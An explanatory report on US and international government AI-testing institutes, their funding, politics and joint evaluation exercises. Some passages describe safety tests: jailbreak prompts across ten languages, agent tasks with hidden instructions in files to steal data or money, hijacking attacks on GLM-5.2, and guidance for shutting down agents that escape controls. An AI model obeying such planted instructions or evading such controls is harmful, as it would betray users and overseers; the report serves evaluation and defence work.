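The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 shows how the center tests models. Z.ai, a Beijing company, had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Staff downloaded it and ran it on the center's own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions. They first reproduced two of the company's published scores to check their setup. They also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, because without it the scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent and would have understated the model's ability.

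The center then combined results from many tests using item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to mark exams. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, which lets the center compare models that attempted different tasks. On the center's scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it about 91 per cent of the time.

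By this measure GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. The gap varies a great deal between individual tests:

| Test (scores in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on browser software | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
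| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| OTIS AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The mathematics test no longer separates the models, but PortBench does. The center wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers cannot have trained their models on the answers. Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but on PortBench the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6. But because the test is private, Z.ai cannot check the center's work.

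The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when asked to build working attacks in ten longer tasks that did not state a malicious purpose. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, but it resisted all 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that the center tried. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, as the report acknowledges, so the tests show only how easily someone could misuse the model by prompting it.

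The GLM-5.2 report doesn't read as advocacy, despite the center's duty to promote American dominance. The center judged the model probably the most capable open-weight system in the world and apparently more resistant to attack than its Chinese rivals. It also published enough of its method for specialists to challenge it. The remaining bias is in which models the center chooses to cover, because it has published nothing as detailed on an American model since it became CAISI.

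### The order of June 2026 and the August framework

After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, security officials in Washington took more interest in who tested such models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, pushed for evaluations to give more weight to security. Trump signed an executive order to that effect on 2 June.

Under the order's voluntary scheme, a developer can give the government access to certain new models for up to 30 days before other outside partners receive them. The order expressly excludes any licensing requirement. Bills in Congress would make review mandatory.

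The maximum is thirty days, which would be ample by the British institute's estimates of how long testing takes, but a developer in a hurry can offer less time or none.

The order also called for a testing framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that the White House had finished it on time and was discussing next steps. The framework covers only cyber-attacks, although the center's mandate also includes biological and chemical weapons. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but had no unusual hacking ability would therefore fall outside the new process.

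Because the framework is unpublished and its threshold for covering a model is classified, outsiders cannot easily tell which agencies run the tests or how they divide the work with the center. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer, cites reports that the center would play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. Some officials feared the opposite because they thought Trump had told a new group to do what the center was already doing.

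It is also unclear what a developer gains by taking part. The most likely benefit is a lower risk that the government will unexpectedly restrict or delay a model. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration restricted access to Anthropic's newest models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A company that lets officials test a model early can learn of their objections before it announces a launch date. If that is the main incentive, the scheme is voluntary in law but gets much of its force from other government powers, such as export controls.

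### The halt on public reports

Within about a week of the signing, Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The stated reason was that the government was still implementing the order. The center could keep testing models and advising other agencies.

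Officials had already intervened once, in May, when they had the center take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while the White House finished drafting the order. In mid-November, NIST's list of AI news still omitted the agreements. The removal didn't cancel them, and the center kept testing, but it left less public information about who had agreed to what.

The Journal's sources disagreed about the motive. Some officials resented the halt, which they saw as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over evaluation. Ordinary security concerns are also a reason for caution, but they would more easily justify editing or delaying the reports than stopping them.

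OpenAI sided with the center. It asked policymakers to give the center more resources and responsibilities, and OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the center's sophisticated testing. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, since it has worked with the center since 2024 and knows what to expect from it. Security agencies might slow down a release, and developers have less experience persuading them. David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI, objected to heavy testing by anyone, arguing that it could delay new products.

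The center still published some assessments of Chinese models during the halt. On 17 July it released its report on GLM-5.2 (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). That summer it also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, with UK AISI, which summarised the model as trailing the leading American models in cyber ability. Either the instruction never applied to Chinese models or officials made exceptions for them. Both reports suited the administration's interest in showing an American lead.

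The GLM-5.2 report includes new figures on American models, which the center needed for comparison. For example, with its outer safeguards off, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent on building browser attacks. The administration was evidently willing to publish some figures on American models when the report was about a Chinese model.

In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then the White House had completed the testing framework, which weakened the original justification for the pause. By 24 November, the pause, which officials had tied to implementing one order, had lasted more than five months, and the latest assessment on the center's home page was still the one from July.

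The center continued to publish guidance. On 16 October it issued, with the National Security Agency and the federal cyber security agency CISA, ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents take serious actions that nobody instructed. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes them in detail. Under the practices, developers should restrict what an agent can reach on a network and have outside auditors check the controls. If an agent escapes them, developers should shut it down, preserve the evidence, and restart it only when senior managers accept the risk. Members of NIST's consortium commented on the text.

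In the practices, the center also asks developers to report incidents and near misses to it and the National Security Agency, again voluntarily. A week earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. The document cites existing legal duties to report to CISA but adds none, so a developer could withhold the details that matter most to the center without breaking any rule.

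### Testing without a say in the decision

The center had its best chance to influence a major decision in the summer of 2026. The government was deciding whether foreigners could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and then whether OpenAI could release GPT-5.6. Both decisions depended on what the models could do, which it was the center's job to measure.

In Transformer's account, the center played a minor part in the episode. Chris Fall, its director at the time, was reportedly briefed on the Anthropic models' abilities, and his staff seem to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline. He then held technical meetings with the company. The Commerce Department, which includes the center, imposed the restriction, but the debate over it took place among people with access to the president. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed the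 department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

This account relies on press reports and unnamed sources, and a technical briefing can shape a decision without leaving a public trace. Still, no one involved has pointed to a test result that settled the matter. The center is in the same department as the officials who control exports, so this case should have shown a link between testing and official decisions if sharing a department were enough to create one.

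Transformer also reports that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American center. That may reflect the difference in resources, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the center's work because developers choose what to include and may have to leave out anything classified. The vulnerabilities that the center's staff found earlier in OpenAI's agent show that they can find serious flaws.

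### Leaders and money

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took charge of the center in April 2026. Four days later the White House asked him to resign. The Journal and Transformer both connect his removal with the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Neither reports a conflict of interest as the motive, although his former job gave some reason for concern because the center tests Anthropic's models.

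His successor, Chris Fall, had closer ties to the administration. He had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit technology research organisation (MeriTalk, *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*). The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall had resigned after about three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Morris, *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*) and was still doing both jobs in November.

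Congress gave the center up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same sum the institute had for 2024–25. Transformer puts the money available in 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Press comparisons with Britain vary depending on whether they count the loan. The British institute has about eight times the American center's annual allocation, or nearly six times its funding with the loan included. It also has more than three times the staff.

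The center has more expertise than its budget suggests. Its head of AI safety in July was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions, and Transformer writes that many regard its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. A small expert team can design good tests and brief other agencies, but it has much less capacity to test several developers' models at once, as the five access agreements imply it will need to.

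### Reporting to the White House

In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the discussions and asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, and its general statement neither confirmed nor denied the arrangement.

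Critics told the agency that the White House might politicise judgments about cyber security and biological weapons, and could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, argued for leaving such policy to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

An informal arrangement is harder to oversee than a formal transfer. If the president moved the center by order, Congress would know whom to question about its findings. Under the reported arrangement, the Commerce Department remains formally responsible for the center, but someone outside the department may be giving it instructions.

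Others see an opportunity in closer contact with the White House, which could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center had little influence in the summer partly because it was distant from the people making the decisions. The British institute got this kind of attention after it moved to the prime minister's office, when Burnham took up its directors' letter.

The British example only partly supports this argument, because the institute has continued to publish. The American center's model reports had been on hold for five months when the new arrangement became public. Access to a president helps an adviser be heard, but outsiders who can't read the advice can't tell whether the president followed it or had it rewritten.

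The center had little independence to lose, because it has always been part of a department that answers to the president. The White House had forced out Burns and stopped the reports months before anyone described the new reporting line. The new line would make such control more routine. Officials who had to intervene openly in June could now comment on a draft before anyone outside knew it existed.

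The promised benefits had not appeared by November, and the center's annual allocation was still $10 million. In October, after a voluntary White House accord with AI companies, Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force to Secure U.S. Lead* names its four leaders, who come from the intelligence services, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, with none from the Commerce Department or NIST.

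### The bill to put the center into law

No statute establishes the center. A bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish it in law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

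The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the present allocation. Obernolte himself called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops bills from exceeding a spending ceiling, which was $20 million for the center. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted more money but did not want the dispute to endanger the bill. The authorised amount would not be guaranteed, because Congress decides actual spending separately each year.

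After committee approval, the bill would still have to pass the full House and the Senate, and then either Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. In late November the center was still using the name the administration had chosen, not the one in the bill.

Supporters hope that a statute would protect the center from a hostile administration and help it recruit people who want a secure job. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that with the extra money the center could do something similar to its present work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The bill would not require developers to submit their models or anyone in government to act on the results.

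The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and give it more authority. Some members of Congress have discussed placing it in the Energy, State or War Department, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing that might delay a product. The Energy Department has expertise in national security and supercomputers. But security agencies publish less than civilian ones, so a move that gave the center more influence inside government could leave outsiders with even fewer of its results.

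A broader draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and have the center license the private auditors of frontier developers. According to Transformer, it had little chance in the present Congress because it would also override many state AI laws, a step most Democrats opposed.

In 2026, the White House left the center open but changed its leadership and kept its reports from the public. A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but to prevent those actions Congress would have to protect the director from dismissal without cause, or require the center to publish its results by a set date with only classified details removed.

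## The international network of government institutes

The British and American institutes both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government bodies compare their methods and sometimes test the same model. Its founding documents give it no power over developers or its own members. Its main potential benefit is making results comparable. If ten members measure models in the same way, a result from one should be useful to the other nine.

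### Founding and rules

Ten countries and the European Union took the first step toward the network at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's text of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) records their "shared ambition" to develop it. The statement lists steps that governments "may" take, such as exchanging tests and sharing information about models' risks, but does not commit them to any of these.

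The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the membership was the same in July 2026. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and were potential members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). In September 2024, however, the US government announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being.

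The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the network as a "forum" and sets four priorities, all qualified with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate": research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. The United States became the first chair, and the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that members would meet in San Francisco to discuss the network's governance, structure and frequency of meetings. Neither the Seoul text nor the mission statement contains a treaty obligation, a shared budget or a voting rule, and later British and American announcements mention none.

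The $11 million announced in San Francisco for research on AI-generated content came from separate pledges. For example, South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia's national science agency promised about $1.4 million a year. The AI Safety Fund, an independently administered collaboration between frontier developers and philanthropic partners, promised another $1 million, so developers helped support the network's first research agenda.

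The network has no common budget, so it depends on the staff and money that its members can spare. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, suggested in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024) that the large differences in funding might affect each institute's influence. The three joint tests fit that prediction, as Britain and Singapore, two of the better-funded members, had leading roles in all of them.

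Britain became Network Coordinator in December 2025. The coordinator organises the drafting of common guidance, but no published document gives it authority to direct another member's work.

### Who is missing

China is the most important country outside the network. India, Germany and Switzerland have testing institutes but are not members themselves, although Germany is represented indirectly through the EU. Kenya is a member even though Schwab and colleagues found no evaluation body there. It is the only African member, and Latin America and the Middle East have none.

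These absences weaken the network's claim to build "internationally recognised" methods. The Chinese government takes no part in the members' discussions of how to test AI models, although Chinese developers make some of the leading open-weight ones. A small group of friendly governments can probably agree faster and share sensitive results more easily, but it cannot assume others will accept its methods.

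The absences also affect the tests. The network has tested models in Hindi and Telugu without India, and in Mandarin and Cantonese without China. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, translated the questions for Hong Kong readers but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some questions useless. One was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

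### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024. They chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and public tests that they knew were probably too easy for it, because they wanted to find out whether three teams would get the same answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores:

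| Test (scores in per cent) | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics: first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K: after joint debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0, reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

For the mathematics test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but their scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to differences in their limits on answer length and in how their software picked out the final number. Singapore's corrected score almost matched the American one. The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, more than the sum of their margins of error (0.6 and 0.5).

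The reading test includes questions that the passage cannot answer, to see whether the model invents something. The test uses the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is how much of the model's answer is correct and recall *R* is how much of the correct answer the model gives. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, and the model scored more than nine points higher in its test than in Britain's.

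The institutes could not remove that difference by debugging, because none of them had made a mistake. The American score measures what the model can do with careful prompting, while the British score measures what it does with little help. The institutes therefore reported a range of results for different prompting strategies, but a regulator with a pass mark would need a single number. If the pass mark were 80, the model would have passed in the American laboratory and failed in the other two. A threshold for dangerous abilities would have the same problem, because those results also depend on elicitation.

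Only the American team ran a third test, in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team used worked examples written in English for every language, which may have lowered the model's scores in the others. The members concluded that they needed native speakers and planned the next exercise around them.

### Ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes that second exercise, whose first results the network presented in Paris in February 2025. The institutes tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model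 into ignoring its safeguards).

Singapore ran the prompts through two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded each response as acceptable or not, and people from the participating institutes then graded the same responses. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

Human graders judged an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, though all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. The models did worst on jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave acceptable responses to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points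 below for the other. The report does not identify which model was which, so it is of little use for choosing between them.

The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 per cent of Japanese responses, 15.0 per cent of Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of Mandarin ones. In Japanese, the disagreement between graders was larger than the gap in safety the exercise was meant to measure. The most common cause of disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model recommended getting legal advice but also explained what kind of sample the test needs. The automated grader accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human grader rejected it.

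The human grades were not fully reliable either. Most languages had few graders, and some graders changed their minds when they saw the same response again.

Britain led a separate cyber-security strand, in which Mistral Large made 800 attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 130,000 attempts at a French test. The members agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which saved them much of the checking they had needed in November. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) warns readers not to treat the results of either strand as evidence that a system is unsafe or fit for release.

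### Agents

The third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, tested models as agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A few were ambiguous, such as a request to send personal information to someone who shared a name with other contacts.

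The two agents passed far less often than the chatbots in the previous exercise. The larger one passed 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one 14 to 35 per cent. But these pass rates are poor measures of safety, because an agent also failed an ambiguous task if it could not use its tools. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks failed during execution. A more competent agent could therefore score higher without being more cautious. Automated grading was also less reliable than before. The better of the two grading models gave results that differed from human grades on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Both were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin they were stricter than the human graders.

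In the other strand, the British institute, the European AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. They changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the result:

- The choice of test had the largest effect. Both models did much worse on Cybench than on InterCode, an easier set.
- New instructions, or the removal of a single tool, made no significant difference.
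- A higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success but not the other's.
- A larger allowance of text hardly helped. One model used up its allowance on about 81 per cent of the Cybench tasks it failed, but it solved few more when the testers doubled the limit.
- Five attempts at each task were about as informative as ten.

In the 2024 reading test, better instructions had been associated with much higher scores, so a team cannot assume that a setting that matters in one kind of test will matter in another. Repetition did matter, though, because each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about half of the InterCode tasks, and a single attempt could easily have misled the testers. The fraud and leakage strand nevertheless reported only one run for each model and language.

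The United States is not listed as a participant, although it attended that month's meeting of the network's directors, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The cyber strand still used a version of Cybench that came from the US center.

None of the three reports describes a pre-deployment evaluation. The British and American institutes jointly tested Claude and o1 before release under their own agreements with the developers. Sharing an unreleased model among ten governments would need far more trust, both from the developers and among the governments.

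### A new name and a list of principles

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The new language was mostly about measuring capabilities and building trust to help people adopt AI, whereas in 2024 the members had written about understanding the risks of advanced AI and minimising harm. This narrower purpose is easier to agree on, since governments that disagree about regulation can still agree that a test report should state its margin of error.

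UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, sets out what the members agreed after San Diego. There are eight principles:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing it.
- Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- Test the model at its best or under ordinary use, depending on the purpose.
- Check the results for faults, for example by reading transcripts.
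- Report each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
- Estimate uncertainty and make the test realistic.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

The members left five questions open: what to prioritise when resources are short, what to publish, how flexible report templates should be, how to test whole AI systems, and whether evaluations should start from a "risk model", an account of how an ability could lead to harm. The British institute builds its own tests around risk models. Although it was the coordinator, it did not get this approach onto the agreed list, because some participants pointed out that many evaluations simply measure performance on public benchmarks.

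AI companies took part in the San Diego discussions. They brought useful experience, but they also helped decide which questions about testing their models counted as settled.

### The July 2026 guidance

The members of the network (abbreviated NAAIMES) met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is a step-by-step guide for third-party evaluators who use existing tests with automated grading. They first define the ability they want to measure, check whether a test measures it, and look for signs that the test is too easy or that the model saw the answers in training. Then they design the procedure, try ways of eliciting the model's best performance, write the code, run the test and look for faults.

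Some of the advice addresses problems that the joint exercises exposed. Evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but they may vary the prompts to find out what each model can do at its best. With this advice, the three teams in 2024 would have known which of their differences to remove and which to explain. Evaluators should also compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample.

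The 2026 guidance does not cover safeguards or the special problems of testing agents, the subjects of the second and third exercises. It also leaves out human uplift studies and the interpretation of results, although the members had made shared approaches to interpretation one of their priorities in 2024. Two evaluators can therefore follow the same procedure, get the same score and disagree about whether it is alarming.

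Individual members wrote about the open questions under their own names. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues for testing an AI product in the setting where people will use it. A hospital's chatbot, for instance, may be connected to patient records and have filters that the underlying model lacks, so a test of the model alone would miss some risks and exaggerate others. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises Singapore's advice to examine how a system reached a result as well as the result.

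Canada's contribution is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from its industry ministry, ISED. It recommends openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous material, jailbreaking methods and test questions that developers could train on. Evaluators can give developers and trusted governments details withheld from the public. The note also shows why margins of error matter. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

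The advice from France's institute starts with the decision that a test will inform. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should first ask who will make the decision and which results would change it, then run quick tests and go deeper only where those show something. This comes closer than anything else in the series to connecting measurement with action, but the decision-maker still chooses which results should change the decision.

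The agreed list of principles and the headings of the July guidance include no common risk thresholds. Governments and companies had agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, and the Centre for Future Generations expected them to be confirmed in Paris in February 2025. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) had also urged members to seek consensus on safety frameworks, the policies in which companies explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. The list of principles doesn't mention these frameworks. A shared threshold would put pressure on governments to act when a model crossed it, so it is much harder to agree on than a rule about reporting uncertainty.

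### Influence and national interests

So far, the network has most clearly influenced its own members. They aligned their software after the first exercise. After the second, they added another grading model and kept the automated grades off the main sheet that the human graders filled in, to avoid influencing them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources also published the July guidance for organisations that assess AI for governments and businesses, in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). But Australia is a member and helped write the guidance, so its publication is little evidence of demand from outside the network.

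The guidance could gain force if binding rules referred to it, most plausibly in Europe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the European AI Office, a member of the network, has enforcement powers. A developer could follow the guidance to help show that its tests meet the code. So far, though, the only visible borrowing is by NAAIMES, which cites the European code and builds mainly on NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary American document that the US center had released as a draft for public comment until the end of March.

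American officials have said openly that they want this kind of influence. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its center would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network and that taking part should help spread American values and counter authoritarian influence. It added that the emerging consensus reflected much of the center's own work, and it credited the center with founding the network in November 2024, seven months before the center took that name.

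National interest does not make the science wrong, because the eight principles are ordinary good practice that a Chinese or Brazilian laboratory could follow without serving American interests. It is more likely to affect which models the members test and which risks they leave out. Canada advises evaluators to disclose interests that might bias them. A government institute with a duty to promote its country's AI industry has such an interest, and NIST, at least, declared it.

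National interests also limit the value of membership. The White House reportedly asked American developers to make the British institute wait for new models, even though Britain was the network's coordinator and the United States a member at the time. Britain could not appeal to the mission statement, which covers only the sharing of results, "as appropriate", and does not mention access to models.

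### A link to the United Nations

In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposes linking the network to the UN's Scientific Panel on AI. Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and co-led a session at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva in July 2026. All 193 UN member states set up the UN panel by resolution. It has 40 researchers from different regions and disciplines and published its first assessment on 1 July. Finlay thinks the network and the panel together could take a more global view of what to measure and how.

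The network and the panel have complementary strengths. The network's members have technical staff and experience of joint testing, while the panel has a mandate from the countries outside the network. The panel's researchers could point out languages or harms that the network's ten mostly wealthy members are likely to overlook, and could help find native speakers to judge the results.

It would be hard to decide how much say to give the panel. If it could choose what the institutes test, their governments would be paying for an agenda they did not control, but the excluded countries would gain little from a panel that could only read the results. The United States would probably resist a panel that could choose the tests, because Trump is hostile to worldwide AI regulation and NIST aims to counter authoritarian influence.

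Finlay's models are the International Civil Aviation Organization, which replaced differing national rules for air travel, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Governments founded both by treaty and fund them jointly, which the network's members have not done for the network. Under a looser arrangement that needs no treaty, the institutes could give the panel their test data and invite its researchers to propose new tests, while each member kept control of its own staff and its agreements with developers.

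## Membership consortia: NIST, the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons

The international network's members are governments, and AI companies have only joined some of its discussions. In a membership consortium, the companies are members. NIST runs the NIST AI Consortium, while six developers fund and govern the Frontier Model Forum. MLCommons is an association in which companies, academics and civil society groups build benchmarks, including AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots.

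| | NIST AI Consortium | Frontier Model Forum | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Organisations with useful expertise, data or models, after screening | Companies able to build or widely deploy frontier models | The working group behind AILuminate is open to outsiders |
| What members give | A signed research agreement and contributions in kind | Fees | Expertise; some organisations are also sponsors |
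| Who leads | NIST | A board with one representative per member | Directors and officers |
| Who approves the output | NIST | The Forum, under its members' board | MLCommons, which alone issues official grades |

### The NIST AI Consortium

NIST (2023) published a notice that November in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, inviting organisations to join its AI Safety Institute Consortium. It received more than 600 letters of interest, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs*, and the consortium brought together more than 280 organisations. NIST (2024) listed the first members in February 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic and Apple, as well as Bank of America, the private evaluator Apollo Research and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation.

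Each member of the NIST consortium signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard federal contract for joint research. Individuals cannot join, but foreign organisations may apply. The agreement must name every employee who takes part, even informally. In its invitation, NIST asks members to contribute expertise, models, data, computing infrastructure or meeting space, and does not mention a fee.

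NIST admits applicants who send a complete letter and pass its internal screening, on a first-come, first-served basis. This makes it harder for NIST to pick members for their views, but it doesn't guarantee a balance between companies and everyone else. A large developer can spare staff more easily than a small charity can.

Members do not control the consortium's agenda, because NIST can change the activities to suit its own priorities and the government's. Only members receive the complete list of activities, and NIST controls what they say in public. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* explains that the amended agreement lets a member describe its participation only in a fixed three-sentence text. A member may repost NIST's announcements but must send any opinion article to NIST for clearance. A member that thought a task group had weakened a test would therefore find it hard to complain publicly.

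The consortium works on methods, and NIST does not evaluate commercial products under it. The US center, the consortium's sister organisation within NIST, tests particular models.

On 29 May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and widened its purpose to include innovation, adoption and the promotion of American AI technology. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. FedScoop, a news site covering federal technology, placed the new name in a broader trend away from "safety". NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that the consortium had been fairly quiet before then. Six task groups now do the work:

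- One drafts a standard for testing AI systems.
- Another develops ways of labelling AI output for ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing the risks and effects of AI.
- A group on evaluation methods looks for gaps and open questions in the science.
- BENGAL, run with the intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, studies misinformation, data leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models, so that intelligence analysts can use them with more confidence.
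- The documentation group writes templates for describing datasets, models and test results.
- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST restarted from the old consortium, shares methods for measuring AI capabilities relevant to those fields.

The last group is closest to the government institutes' dangerous-capability tests. NIST kept it despite removing "safety" from the name, so the technical work changed less than the new name suggests.

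### From task group to standard

The testing group's main product will be a "zero draft", a proposed standard that NIST makes as complete as possible before a standards body starts work on it. NIST adopted this method because people had asked for AI standards quickly and for more kinds of experts to help write them, and it is hard to do both.

NIST proposed four topics and chose two, testing and documentation. For each topic it publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it. The consortium is only one source of advice. Dunietz's slides on the project, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, also list emails from the public, listening sessions held by outside organisations, and a working group that coordinates AI standards. NIST decides what to accept and describes the results as its own proposals.

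NIST next plans to submit the testing draft to INCITS/AI, a private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in an international subcommittee on AI standards. The subcommittee, SC 42, belongs to two standards organisations, ISO and IEC. After the submission, NIST would no longer control the text, and SC 42's participants could change it or decline to take it up.

Even a finished ISO standard would be voluntary. It could become binding through adoption by reference, for example if a government contract required suppliers to test their systems according to the standard, or if a law required this of a whole market. Until then, a company can influence the text at every stage without anyone describing it as regulation.

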